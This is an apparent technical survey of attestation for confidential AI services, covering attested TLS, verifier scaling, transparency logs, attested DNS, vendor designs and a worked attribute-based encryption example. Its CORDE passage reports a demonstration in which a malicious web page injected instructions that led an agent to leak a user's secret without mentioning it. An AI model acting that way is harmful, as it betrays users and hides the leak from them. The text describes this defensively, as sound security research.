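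Their November update counts 20 published CVEs against systems that attest during the handshake. That number overstates the relay problem because it includes flaws in areas such as authorisation, key storage and parsing. The highest-scoring CVE, at 9.6, concerns Contrast policies that failed to detect some substituted software images.

### Before, during or after the handshake

RA-TLS creates its quote before any client connects. This keeps the handshake quick, but the quote can't contain anything specific to the connection or reflect what has happened since the enclave produced it.

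In attestation during the handshake, the client sends a nonce in its opening message and the server returns a new quote before the handshake ends, which avoids an extra round trip. In 2024, Sardar favoured this approach for that reason and expected formal verification to establish its security, but his later analysis changed his view. Sardar and colleagues now also object that a slow quote can make the handshake time out, and that a client can learn about the server's hardware and firmware before identifying itself.

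In attestation after the handshake, the client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake and then exchange evidence over the connection. By then both have the session secret, so the server can put a value derived from it in the quote. A man in the middle has a different secret on each side, so the enclave's quote won't match the client's connection. Sardar (2026) proposes building this on Exported Authenticators, an existing standard for proving an identity over an open TLS connection. The client must wait for another exchange and hold back its data until the check succeeds, but the server can attest again later without reconnecting, which suits continuous monitoring of a machine.

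*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, which attests that the server's key share for a connection came from inside the protected virtual machine. It blocks outbound traffic until the check succeeds. An attacker with a stolen certificate key would also need the secret behind that key share to pass the check. TLSLatch works without changes to applications, TLS libraries or certificates.

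The IETF has set up a working group to standardise attested TLS. Under its charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the SEAT group will write a protocol that

- works only with version 1.3 of TLS and its counterpart for datagrams,
- binds the evidence to the connection and allows new evidence for each one,
- keeps the usual authentication of the server, which addresses diversion, and
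- may add extensions but can't change existing TLS messages or the way TLS derives its keys.

The charter also calls for formal analysis alongside the specification, which Sardar (2026) describes as a first for an IETF working group.

SEAT has not yet settled on a protocol, and its charter allows attestation during or after the handshake. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) propose attesting during the handshake. Later versions of the draft add an optional step after the handshake for repeated attestation. Sardar and colleagues argue that the handshake part still lacks a shared secret, and that the later step makes attesting during the handshake unnecessary. Their objection seems strong for a service that will attest repeatedly anyway, but weaker for short connections, where the extra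 round trip accounts for more of the delay.

### Fresh quotes and reused ones

Binding ties a quote to a key or connection, while freshness limits how old the quote can be. A nonce provides only freshness, as the forwarding attack at the start of this section shows. RA-TLS provides binding but no nonce, because the enclave generates its quote before the client connects.

If each of the 10,000 tablets connects once a day and sends its own nonce, the 50 machines have to produce 10,000 quotes a day. With RA-TLS and one restart per machine per day, they produce only 50.

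In return, the tablet gets less information about the machine's present state. Like a token in the passport pattern, the certificate may have been issued before a revocation, though the tablet can fetch the current revocation list itself. Knauth and colleagues also recommend short certificate lifetimes, with a new key and quote for each certificate. But an ECDSA quote has no date, and the enclave signs the certificate's expiry date with its own key. Someone who stole that key could put the same quote in a new certificate with a later expiry date, so expiry doesn't reliably limit the damage from a leak.

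When each client gets a new quote, the nonce in it shows that the enclave is still running and that its processor can still produce a quote, but the measurement still covers only the program's starting state.

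## What attestation costs when clients and machines multiply

The hospital has 10,000 tablets and the AI company runs 50 machines, which makes 500,000 possible tablet-machine pairs. Each software release changes the measurement, so a tablet has to recheck every machine it connects to.

Let *C* be the number of clients and *M* the number of machines. If every client checks every machine itself, a release needs up to *C* × *M* verifications. A shared verifier could instead check each machine once and give every client one result that covers them all, which takes about *M* + *C*. For the hospital:

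- **Direct checking:** 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 verifications
- **Shared verifier:** 50 + 10,000 = 10,050 verifications

The first figure assumes that every tablet connects to every machine and stores the verification result until the next release. If the load balancer picks a machine at random for each note, a tablet that has sent *n* notes has connected to 50 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) different machines on average. That is about 17 machines after 20 notes and 49 after 200, so at 20 notes a day the number of verifications nearly reaches the first figure in ten days. If the balancer always sends a tablet to the same machine, the tablets need only 10,000 verifications in total, but when a machine fails, its 200 tablets must each verify another one.

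Tablets that ask for a new quote on every connection can't reuse earlier results, so their total depends on how often they connect.

### How long one attestation takes

The client's wait has four main parts:

*T* = *T*(quote) + *T*(collateral) + *n* × *L* + *T*(check)

Here *L* is the one-way network delay, and *n* is the number of messages that the two sides have to send one after another.

The time to produce a quote varies widely. On an AMD SEV-SNP machine, *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports 4.4 to 4.7 milliseconds (ms). Gu and colleagues measured 3.4 ms on a processor from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon. *Proof of Cloud* timed 500 TDX attestations on Google Cloud and another 500 on a local server, and found that each took about 50 ms on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on the local server. The researchers suspect that differences in host configuration, possibly including caching,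 explain the gap, so the operator's set-up may matter as much as the choice of processor.

Schambach and colleagues measured the whole attestation process on a machine with TDX and an NVIDIA H200 GPU. It took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. Their verifier ran on the same host, which excluded network latency, and Intel's collateral was already cached locally. The verifier also skipped Intel's check of the quote, because the processor was a pre-production model with a different root key. A real client would therefore probably wait longer. The GPU may not be the main cause of the delay, since TDX alone took almost as long on the local server in *Proof of Cloud*.

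However, the GPU adds to the collateral. The verifier sends NVIDIA several revocation requests, and each reference file it downloads has another certificate chain to check, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A verifier can avoid some downloads by keeping copies of these files.

*Bellerophon* (Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift) added artificial delays between an SGX enclave and its verifier to measure the effect of distance. With Intel's older EPID scheme, creating and attesting the enclave took 580 ms with no added delay. Each 10 ms of one-way delay added about 160 ms, because each side sent roughly eight messages. The paper puts ECDSA attestation at 132 ms plus eight one-way delays, or 212 ms when each delay is 10 ms.

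They also compared their measurements with start-up times for Amazon's serverless functions, small programs that the cloud provider starts when a request arrives. With 10 ms of network latency, attestation increased start-up time by 40 to 400%. This is only a rough guide, because they ran their tests on small desktop computers and took Amazon's figures from published work.

Distance doesn't have to add this much delay. Gu and colleagues' TLSLatch, which overlaps attestation with the TLS handshake, added about 4 ms to a small request whether the network round trip took 0.3 ms or 100 ms.

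Checking a quote is usually the quickest part of attestation. Gu and colleagues' client did it in 0.24 ms. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), which tested an enclave on Amazon's Nitro platform, reports that 95% of checks finished within 4.8 ms.

### Attestation time and the model's answer

Whether a delay matters depends on how often the client encounters it and how long the model takes to answer. Some delays occur only when a machine starts, and clients wait for that only if the operator launches machines on demand. *Reducio* (Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) lists boot times for four confidential virtual machine systems. An AI machine also has to load its model, which takes much longer than booting. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) reports loading times for models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

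Other overhead comes with each connection or request. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) measured both kinds for a router that runs in an enclave and forwards requests to commercial language models.

| When the client or operator pays | What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine start-up | Booting a confidential virtual machine (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 0.3 to 6.8 s |
| Machine start-up | Rebooting and loading a model (Li and colleagues) | 92 to 200 s |
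| Attestation, often once per connection | TDX and H200, without network latency (Schambach and colleagues) | 1.16 s |
| Each connection | Opening an attested session with the router (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*) | 12 ms |
| Each request | Passing through the router (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*) | 5.7 ms |
| For comparison | First token from an 8-billion-parameter model on a confidential GPU, without network latency (Li and colleagues) | 0.13 s |
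| For comparison | First byte from a commercial model (*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*) | 1.3 s |

The router's figures are low partly because its enclave sits in front of the model and covers no GPU. They show that attesting a gateway adds little to a wait of a second or more, but they are weaker evidence of how much attesting the machine that runs the model would add.

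For that machine, adding 1.16 seconds would nearly double the wait for a commercial model's first output and make the wait for the small model's about ten times as long. If the tablet reuses the connection for 20 notes, the delay averages 58 ms per note, less than 2% of the 3.3 seconds the commercial model took to complete its answer.

The GPU's confidential mode also slows every request, whether or not anyone attests the machine. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, running in a confidential virtual machine with the GPU in this mode added 11 to 38% to the time before the first token and 35 to 74% to the time between tokens. The overhead shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. For a long answer, this slowdown can add more time than the attestation did.

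### When many clients connect at once

A machine that produces one quote in a few milliseconds can still keep clients waiting when many request quotes at once. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* tested ten simultaneous requests on SEV-SNP and found that the machine handled them one at a time, and that adding threads did not help. The first request took about 4.4 ms and the tenth about 44 ms.

At that rate, a machine can produce about 227 quotes a second. If all 10,000 tablets reconnected at once and spread evenly over the 50 machines, the last tablet would wait about 0.9 seconds for its quote. If only one machine had come back after an outage, the last tablet would wait 44 seconds.

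The paper suggests that virtual TPMs might scale better. That seems doubtful for individual requests, since *Proof of Cloud* measured about 0.3 seconds per virtual TPM quote.

Gu and colleagues found a similar limit on their Hygon server, which could handle 270 to 290 attested connections a second. When one quote covered a batch of connections, the server handled about 2,900 a second, 94% of its rate without attestation. But this version lets clients send data before the check finishes. With a quote every five seconds, the oldest connection in a batch waited more than four seconds for confirmation. A tablet would already have sent its note by then.

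### Work for clients and operators

Ordinary attestation requires the client, or someone acting for it, to be online when an enclave starts and needs its secrets. Jegan and colleagues point out that clients also have to run a verifier and decide when and how to release those secrets. A commercial secret manager can contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The hospital's tablets need to do less, but they still can't check a machine without a connection.

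Clients also have to keep reference values up to date. In *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures*, Jing, Steiner and colleagues (2025) warn of a "combinatorial explosion" as services mix hardware from different vendors. Their example is a cancer-screening program that sends CT scans to one company's GPU service and uses another company's storage, each with its own hardware and software versions.

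Suppose the AI company used three processor models, four firmware versions, five operating system images and three GPU drivers. If a single measurement covered the whole combination, the verifier might need 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180 reference values. With a separate measurement for each component, the verifier would need only 15, but somebody would still have to decide which combinations were safe.

Harmless differences can also change a measurement, and Jing and colleagues give a virtual machine's memory size and environment variables as examples. When a service adds machines as demand rises, each new machine needs its own attestation, and clients can't know in advance which machines will exist.

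Li and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments when an automatic update changed three boot-menu entries on their virtual machine. Intel's patch status was still up to date, but their verifier rejected the machine and withheld the decryption key. This was correct, since a verifier can't distinguish an unapproved update from an attack. In a hospital, though, the summaries would stop until someone approved the new values.

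A standard quote format would reduce vendor-specific code in verifiers, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues argue that one such proposal mainly moves the work elsewhere. Each machine would have to supply complete, current reference values for its own components. The verifier would still have to decide whose signatures on those values to accept, and track revocations.

On weak devices, the verifier's code may be a bigger problem than its processing time. TLSLatch's client software used 1 to 4 ms of processor time per request and 6 to 22 megabytes of memory. Gu and colleagues measured this on a Linux virtual machine, a Windows PC and a Mac, so the figures may not hold for a small medical sensor. Each type of client also needed its own way of holding back traffic until the check finished, so a hospital with several kinds of device would have to install and update several versions.

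To let clients check every component, operators have to reveal which hardware and software they use, and sometimes which other companies' services they depend on. Jing and colleagues note that operators often hide these details for security and operational reasons. A virtual TPM's certificates can also reveal a machine's cloud region and zone, according to *Proof of Cloud*. Since each ECDSA quote carries an identifier for the machine that produced it, a client that collected enough quotes could estimate the size of the fleet.

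*Proof of Cloud* suggests checking the virtual TPM's evidence inside the confidential virtual machine and releasing only a yes-or-no answer. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could let outsiders verify that answer. Cloud providers would first have to publish the list of approved certificates or machines that the proof relies on. The researchers expect persuading them to do so to be the main difficulty.

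### When the cost hardly matters

A shared verifier reduces the number of checks only if *C* × *M* > *C* + *M*, or equivalently (*C* − 1)(*M* − 1) > 1. With one client or one machine, direct checking takes fewer verifications. In Li and colleagues' service, a client and the owner of a private model add-on each verify the same virtual machine, so direct checking takes two verifications and a shared verifier would take three. Their largest model also needed about 11 seconds per request on an ordinary processor, so a one-second attestation would hardly have been noticeable.

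Long sessions help for the same reason. A tablet that opens one connection at the start of a shift might wait a second or two and then send notes all day, but the quote would be hours old by the end.

Attestation adds the most time, relative to running time, to short jobs on newly started enclaves. Jegan and colleagues tested a function that added two numbers in 38 ms. ECDSA attestation with 10 ms of network delay would take 212 ms, more than five times as long. Another function ran for nearly 11 seconds, and the same attestation would add only about 2% to that time.

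## How AI services let many clients share one verification

A verifier can check each of the hospital's 50 machines once and let all 10,000 tablets rely on the result. The tablets then need a way to confirm that result with little work, and some assurance that the AI company isn't showing different software to different people. Services meet both needs with signed tokens, public logs and attested names, often used together.

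### Tokens from a verifier service

In the passport pattern described earlier, a machine gets a signed token from a verifier service and shows it to every tablet that connects. The tablet checks the verifier's signature, the expiry time and which policy the verifier applied. The token must also cover the machine's public key, for the same reason a quote must.

The verifier's workload then depends on how long tokens last, not on the number of tablets. If tokens last five minutes, 50 machines need 14,400 checks a day. If every tablet instead sent 20 notes a day and asked for a new quote each time, the verifier would need to do 200,000 checks. It would need to do only 10,000 if every tablet connected once a day. Tokens that last an hour would cut the 14,400 checks to 1,200, but tablets might then accept a machine for up to an hour after Intel revoked its key.

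Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that uses tokens from Intel Trust Authority on some of its machines. Each token is valid for only a few minutes. Intel issues one only if the machine's measurements match a registered policy, and the token contains the policy's name and hash. Intel also offers to prove, with SGX quotes, that every part of the Intel service that produced a given token ran unmodified code. A client that wants this proof has to check quotes again, which the token was meant to make unnecessary, but it doesn't have to do so for every token.

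Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, object to verifier services more generally, because a global service can't easily enforce each customer's policy, and its delays and outages affect everyone who depends on it.

A token from TrustMee, the verifier that runs checking code supplied by each machine, is only as trustworthy as the policy applied to that code. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues therefore require the verifier to choose its policy without relying on anything the supplied code reports. Otherwise, malicious code could report that it had checked a TDX machine, and the verifier would judge its invented measurements under the TDX policy. TrustMee calculates the code's hash itself, and the policy lists the permitted hashes or signers. Code from unknown signers still runs, but with limited computing time and no network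 access.

The same TrustMee program verified evidence from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and from two software-level schemes that the existing Trustee verifier doesn't support. Once the checking code was loaded, TrustMee was as fast as Trustee for SGX and TDX, and less than 3 ms slower for SEV-SNP. One of the software-level schemes lists the programs, commands and debugging features that a confidential container permits, whereas Trustee gives only a hash of the rules. The hospital could use this list to refuse machines on which administrators can open a command line. However, TrustMee can't detect errors in approved checking code.

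### Transparency logs

A dishonest AI company could run harmless software for most customers but give one hospital a version that copies its notes. Each version could have valid quotes and match a reference value that the company had published to somebody. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public list of approved software that the operator can only add to, and clients refuse any machine whose measurement is not on it.

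A tablet can't download the whole list for every connection, so logs typically use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose the log contains four releases of the summarising program, with hashes h₁ to h₄. If H is the hash function, then

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The log's operator signs the root. If a machine runs release 3, it can prove that this release is in the log by sending the tablet just two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. This is an *inclusion proof*. The tablet

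1. hashes the entry for release 3 to get h₃,
2. combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and
3. combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compares the result with the signed root.

A different release would give a different root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

The tablet also needs a *consistency proof*, a check that nobody has rewritten the log since its last visit. When the company adds release 5, the new root is H(old root, h₅). A tablet that has stored the old root can request h₅ and recalculate the new one. If the company had removed or altered release 3 in the meantime, the result wouldn't match the company's new root.

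With these checks in place, the company can't give one hospital a special version without publishing an entry for it. The log doesn't prevent a bad release, though. Somebody has to notice the entry and find out what the software does. Apple keeps such a log for Private Cloud Compute and promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. A logged release could therefore handle requests for some time before outsiders can examine it.

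A company that controls the log could also keep two versions of it, one for the targeted hospital and another for everyone else. Each would have valid proofs and a consistent history. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* tested a client against a live public log, and the client rejected unlogged software, software that didn't match its entry, and a log that had been forked or rolled back. But the paper acknowledges that a single client can compare the log only with what it saw earlier. Detecting two versions takes several clients that compare signed roots, or independent witnesses who monitor the log.

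Another approach is to run the log inside an enclave, so that its operator can't alter it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't rule out a split view either. A provider could start two genuine log enclaves, write to one and show users the other, and both would pass attestation. In CORDE, the paper's system, each log enclave generates its own key pair. The AI machine is tied to one log's public key, and users check that the records they read come from the log with that key.

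CORDE uses its log to record data that leaves the enclave. An AI agent may need to search the web or call another company's service, and the request can reveal something private. CORDE's software must log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason before it sends anything. Over 723 benchmark tasks, logging raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, an increase of 0.44%. In a demonstration, a malicious web page tricked the agent into sending out a user's secret, and the agent's answer didn't mention the leak. Logging didn't prevent the leak, but it let the user find it afterward.

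### Attested names

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose *attested DNS*, in which the name server also checks quotes:

1. A new machine generates its keys and obtains a quote that covers them, along with its name and address.
2. The machine sends the quote to the name server, which itself runs in enclaves.
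3. The name server checks the quote against the policy that the service's owner has set for that name.
4. If the quote passes, the server publishes the machine's address, quote and public key under the name, and records the change in an append-only log.

When a tablet looks up the name, it receives the quote with the address. It can check the quote during the TLS handshake, as long as it sends the notes only after the check succeeds. Ordinary DNS caches keep copies, so most tablets don't need to contact the name server, and the machine doesn't have to produce a quote for each tablet.

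Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tested this with a Firefox extension and an AI service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Checking a quote took 13 ms for SEV-SNP and 27 ms for SGX, less than the 40 ms TLS handshake, so the browser was ready to send its request after 41 ms with or without attestation. Attestation instead adds time at machine start-up, where registration took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, or 2.1 seconds if the name server had to fetch missing SGX collateral. Getting an ordinary web certificate took about seven seconds more.

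A tablet with its own reference values gets about the same protection as with RA-TLS, and is likewise vulnerable if the machine's private key leaks. A tablet that has never used the service can get the policy from the name server, but it must trust the owner who wrote that policy, although the log makes later changes visible.

A browser without an extension can also benefit. The name server requests web certificates only for keys belonging to registered machines, and under the DNS records for that name, certificate authorities must not issue any others. The browser never receives a quote, so it relies on the name server to have checked one and on certificate authorities to follow the records. If an authority ignored them, the browser would accept the bad certificate, though somebody might later find it in the public certificate logs.

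### Services that depend on other services

A single name or token is not enough if the machine passes the data to other companies' services, as in the cancer-screening example from the previous section. Jing and colleagues propose *scale-out attestation*, which checks the hardware separately from each program.

An enclave called the infrastructure agent checks the hardware and basic software of every machine and gives a shared private key to those that pass. A customer attests only this agent, then encrypts its program's settings and secrets with the matching public key and lets the cloud provider choose a machine. Only a machine that has passed the check can decrypt them.

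Each program also gets an *abstract service identity*, a hash of the settings that affect what it does. The hash leaves out harmless differences such as memory size, so all 50 copies of a program share one identity and clients need only one reference value. A program checks the identity of every service it connects to. Each identity also covers the service's rules for checking others, so the hospital can rely on a storage system it never contacts directly. Someone still has to decide which settings to include, and a harmful change to an omitted setting wouldn't alter the identity.

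On two machines, these checks increased the median time to start a program from 17.7 to 18.0 ms. Opening a connection usually took 63 to 141 microseconds instead of about 50, until the software that handles connections ran out of capacity. The figures are encouraging, but they cover only looking up and comparing identities, not producing and checking hardware quotes. Jing and colleagues had also not finished the infrastructure agent.

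### A request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An iPhone checks Apple's servers itself, but it relies on inspections that Apple and others carry out once for everyone. For its own servers, Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing and inspects each machine again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys.

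When an iPhone needs to send a request, Apple's load balancer gives it a list of servers that are likely to be free. The phone checks the servers' certificates and confirms that their measurements match a release in the transparency log before encrypting the request's key for those servers. The load balancer can't decrypt the request or add a server that fails the check.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised server. It uses Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), which sends each request through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's network address but can't read the encrypted content, while the service can decrypt the content but sees only the relay's address. To link a phone's address to the content, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the service or persuade them to cooperate.

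Apple still needs to know that the request comes from a legitimate device, so the phone includes a single-use credential based on a blind signature, which means Apple signed a value without seeing it. Apple can later verify its signature but can't tell which device received it.

The load balancer can't route a particular user's requests to a compromised server because it receives requests without the sender's identity. Encrypting each request for only a few servers also limits how many requests a compromised server can read. If a phone encrypted its request for 3 servers chosen at random from 50, a given compromised server could read about 6% of requests. OHTTP does not hide identifying details in the request itself, such as a patient's name in a note.

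Outside researchers share the work of examining the software. Apple publishes the software images and a virtual version of its server for testing, and AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that the published source code includes the parts that create and check attestations. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's system that earned its finder $150,000. This shows that outsiders do examine the software, and that it can pass attestation and still need fixing.

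In June 2026, Apple announced a version of Private Cloud Compute that runs in Google's data centres. This version also uses Google's Titan security chip, according to CIO Dive. Converge Digest adds that Apple keeps cryptographically verifiable inventories of the hardware and uses root keys from several vendors. Phones still accept only software Apple has approved, but they now depend on more hardware makers. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the expansion was still a preview, that Apple would keep using its own servers, and that it planned an updated security guide for later in the year.

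### Cohere, Meta and Google

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted offers both attestation patterns. The customer runs a proxy program on its own network, and the proxy checks the service before encrypting any data. Which pattern it uses depends on the service's processors:

| | AMD SEV-SNP: background check | Intel TDX: passport |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the CPU's evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
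| Who checks the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's service, whose signed result the proxy verifies | Intel Trust Authority |
| How the proxy knows the result is recent | It sends a new nonce whenever it fetches the service's encryption key | The token expires after a few minutes |
| Where the approved policy comes from | A signed release recorded in a public log | A policy registered with Intel, identified by hash in the token |

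The hospital could send the notes from all 10,000 tablets through one proxy. The tablets would then need no attestation software, but anyone who took over the proxy could read every note.

Cohere also uses OHTTP, but for a different purpose from Apple. Cohere encrypts each request with a key from an attested machine so that the load balancer can't read it. Its design has no relay run by a separate company, so OHTTP hides the content of a request but not which customer sent it. This may matter less to a hospital with its own account and contract than to a member of the public asking about an illness.

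Clients of Meta's Private Processing share less of the verification. Each client sends its own nonce and receives a new quote during the TLS handshake, so clients can't reuse each other's results. The connection also still has the relay weakness described earlier. All clients do benefit from outside reviews, such as the one by Trail of Bits.

Outsiders can verify less about Google's Private AI Compute. As *OpenPcc* noted, without published source code or binaries, a client can at most confirm that a machine runs the software Google says it should. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential TPU, an AI accelerator that Google designed and paired with AMD processors. AMD can vouch for the processor, but customers would presumably need Google, which also runs the data centre, to vouch for the accelerator.

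### Checks that users delegate without noticing

Users of CORDE attest only the CPU's enclave. Software inside the enclave checks the GPU and the model files, and starts the model only if both are as expected. Shiina and colleagues state that users delegate GPU verification to the service. This is reasonable because trust in the GPU depends on the CPU's attestation anyway.

However, users give up some control because the service decides which GPU firmware is acceptable. They can learn its rules only by reading the code or trusting someone who has. The check also happens before the model starts, so if NVIDIA later revoked a GPU's certificate, the machine could keep answering requests until the check ran again.

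An API router, which gives customers one address and one account for many companies' models, can hide a larger gap in verification. It ends the client's TLS connection and opens another to the model provider, so it handles every prompt and answer as plain text. If the hospital's software used a router, the tablets couldn't verify that the router had checked the AI company's 50 machines. Even if it had, the router could still read the notes. Jing and colleagues describe a similar problem with load balancers that read requests, where the client has to check the balancer and the balancer has to check the machines behind it.

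A malicious router can also change answers. Coding agents run commands that a model sends them, so a router could alter a command or replace a software package with a harmful one that has a similar name. The router could limit these changes to certain requests, which would make them hard to find by testing.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes AEGIS, a router that puts only its relaying code in an enclave and leaves accounts and billing outside. The client checks the enclave before sending anything. Some other attested routers provide their proof with the answer, by which time a dishonest router has already read the prompt. In tests, four kinds of attack worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

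The relaying code is only 851 lines, so customers could realistically review it. One AI coding agent found eight of the ten flaws that the researchers planted, and another found all ten. This is only modest evidence that review works, because a determined attacker would hide a flaw more carefully.

AEGIS doesn't hide the size or timing of messages, and an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from the lengths of the chunks in a model's streamed answer. Its attestation covers the router but not the model provider, which receives the prompt as plain text and proves nothing about its own machines. A router could require an attestation quote from the next machine and pass on only encrypted data, but the prototype doesn't do this.

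## How attribute-based encryption works

A tablet that uploads a note for later processing doesn't know which of the 50 machines will open it. With ordinary public-key encryption, it would need an up-to-date list of sound machines and would have to encrypt the note's key for each of them. Attribute-based encryption (ABE) lets it describe the recipient instead. If the hospital wants only inference machines in Germany or France to read its notes, the tablet encrypts them under the policy

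service = inference AND (country = DE OR country = FR)

An issuer decides which attributes each machine has and gives it a matching attribute key. Any machine whose attributes satisfy the policy can then decrypt the note. The usual alternative is a trusted server that stores the data and checks each request, but anyone who breaks into such a server can read everything on it (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007, *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*).

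ABE enforces the policy but can't establish whether a machine's attributes are true. The issuer has to check them, and attestation is one way to do that.

### Policies in the data and policies in the keys

In *key-policy* ABE, the sender labels the data with attributes and the issuer builds a policy into each key. Goyal, Pandey and colleagues developed this form in *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* (2006). A tablet might label a note "cardiology" and "Germany", and one machine's key might open any data whose labels satisfy "Germany AND (cardiology OR radiology)". The sender controls only the labels and has to rely on the issuer to choose sensible policies.

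In *ciphertext-policy* ABE, the sender instead attaches a policy to the data, and each key contains its holder's attributes. The hospital example takes this form, which suits a client with its own rules about where data may go. Identity-based encryption, which a later section uses, is the special case in which the only attribute is a name.

Policies can combine attributes using AND, OR and thresholds such as "two of these three". NOT is more awkward, because the issuer has to create a separate attribute for the absence of each property. Policies can also compare numbers by treating each binary digit as an attribute. With four-digit binary numbers, "patch level ≥ 12" means that the first two digits are both 1, so a machine at level 13 (1101) qualifies and one at level 11 (1011) does not.

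In Bethencourt and colleagues' scheme, the policy is sent unencrypted alongside the encrypted data. The host can't read the note, but it can see which kinds of machine may decrypt it.

### Splitting a secret to fit the policy

To encrypt, the tablet picks a random secret number and splits it into shares, one for each attribute in the policy. The secret can be recovered only from a set of shares whose attributes together satisfy the policy.

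The method works with small numbers. Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, and that the secret is 7. The AND in the policy needs both of its branches. The tablet therefore picks a random line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as

q(x) = 7 + 3x

The "service = inference" branch gets q(1) = 10. The country branch gets q(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Either country satisfies the OR, so "country = DE" and "country = FR" both get the share 2.

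Two points determine a line, and the value of this one at zero is

2 × q(1) − q(2) = 2 × 10 − 2 = 18 = 7 (modulo 11)

A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because someone who has only the share 10 can draw a line through it to any of the 11 possible secrets. For a threshold of *k* branches, the tablet uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine.

If the tablet sent the shares openly, anyone could combine them. The encryption has to tie each share to an attribute, so that only someone whose key has that attribute can use it.

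### Pairings

The scheme stores its secret numbers as exponents. Given a fixed element *g* of a suitable mathematical group, anyone can compute g^a from *a*, but an ordinary computer can't feasibly find *a* from g^a. Anyone who has g^a and g^b can multiply them to get g^(a+b), which adds the secret numbers, but getting g^(ab), which multiplies the secret numbers, is much harder.

A *bilinear pairing* makes one such multiplication possible. It is a function e that takes two elements of the group and returns an element of a second group, with the property

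e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)

A machine can therefore combine a number hidden in its key with one hidden in the encrypted data without learning either. The result is in the second group, so the machine can't pair it again.

Exponents follow the same remainder arithmetic as the shares, but modulo a very large prime instead of 11.

### The four algorithms

At Setup, the issuer picks two random numbers, α and β. For each machine it picks another random number *r*, and a further number rⱼ for each attribute *j* that the machine has. The tablet picks the secret *s* and calculates a share qⱼ for each attribute in the policy. H is a hash function that turns an attribute's name into a group element. If each attribute appears only once in the policy, Bethencourt and colleagues' construction is:

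| Algorithm | Who runs it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Issuer, once | Public key: g, h = g^β and e(g,g)^α. Master key: β and g^α |
| KeyGen | Issuer, for each machine | D = g^((α+r)/β) and, for each of the machine's attributes, Dⱼ = g^r · H(j)^(rⱼ) and D′ⱼ = g^(rⱼ) |
| Encrypt | Tablet | C₀ = m · e(g,g)^(αs), C = h^s and, for each attribute in the policy, Cⱼ = g^(qⱼ) and C′ⱼ = H(j)^(qⱼ) |
| Decrypt | Machine | m |

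The message *m* is a random group element, not the note itself. The tablet derives a symmetric key from *m* and encrypts the note with that key, as in the hybrid encryption described earlier. *In-app Cryptographically-Enforced Selective Access Control for Microsoft Office and Similar Platforms*, by Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Tam, encrypts spreadsheet cells the same way, partly because ABE's output can be several orders of magnitude larger than the message.

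To recover *m*, the machine needs e(g,g)^(αs). It first pairs C with D, and β cancels:

e(C, D) = e(g^(βs), g^((α+r)/β)) = e(g,g)^(αs) · e(g,g)^(rs)

The first factor is the one the machine needs, but the second blinds it. To remove the second factor, the machine has to compute it separately from the shares. For each attribute that appears in both its key and the policy, it calculates

e(Dⱼ, Cⱼ) = e(g,g)^(r·qⱼ) · e(H(j),g)^(rⱼ·qⱼ)

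e(D′ⱼ, C′ⱼ) = e(H(j),g)^(rⱼ·qⱼ)

Dividing the first result by the second leaves e(g,g)^(r·qⱼ). The terms with H(j) cancel only when the key and the share are for the same attribute.

With the numbers from the example, a German inference machine now has e(g,g)^(10r) and e(g,g)^(2r). It squares the first and divides by the second, which is the same calculation as before but in the exponent:

e(g,g)^(2×10r − 2r) = e(g,g)^(18r) = e(g,g)^(7r)

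Since *s* is 7, this is the blinding factor e(g,g)^(rs). The machine divides it out to get e(g,g)^(αs), which it uses to recover *m*. It never obtains *s*, *r* or α. An inference machine in the United States gets only e(g,g)^(10r), so it can't recover *m*.

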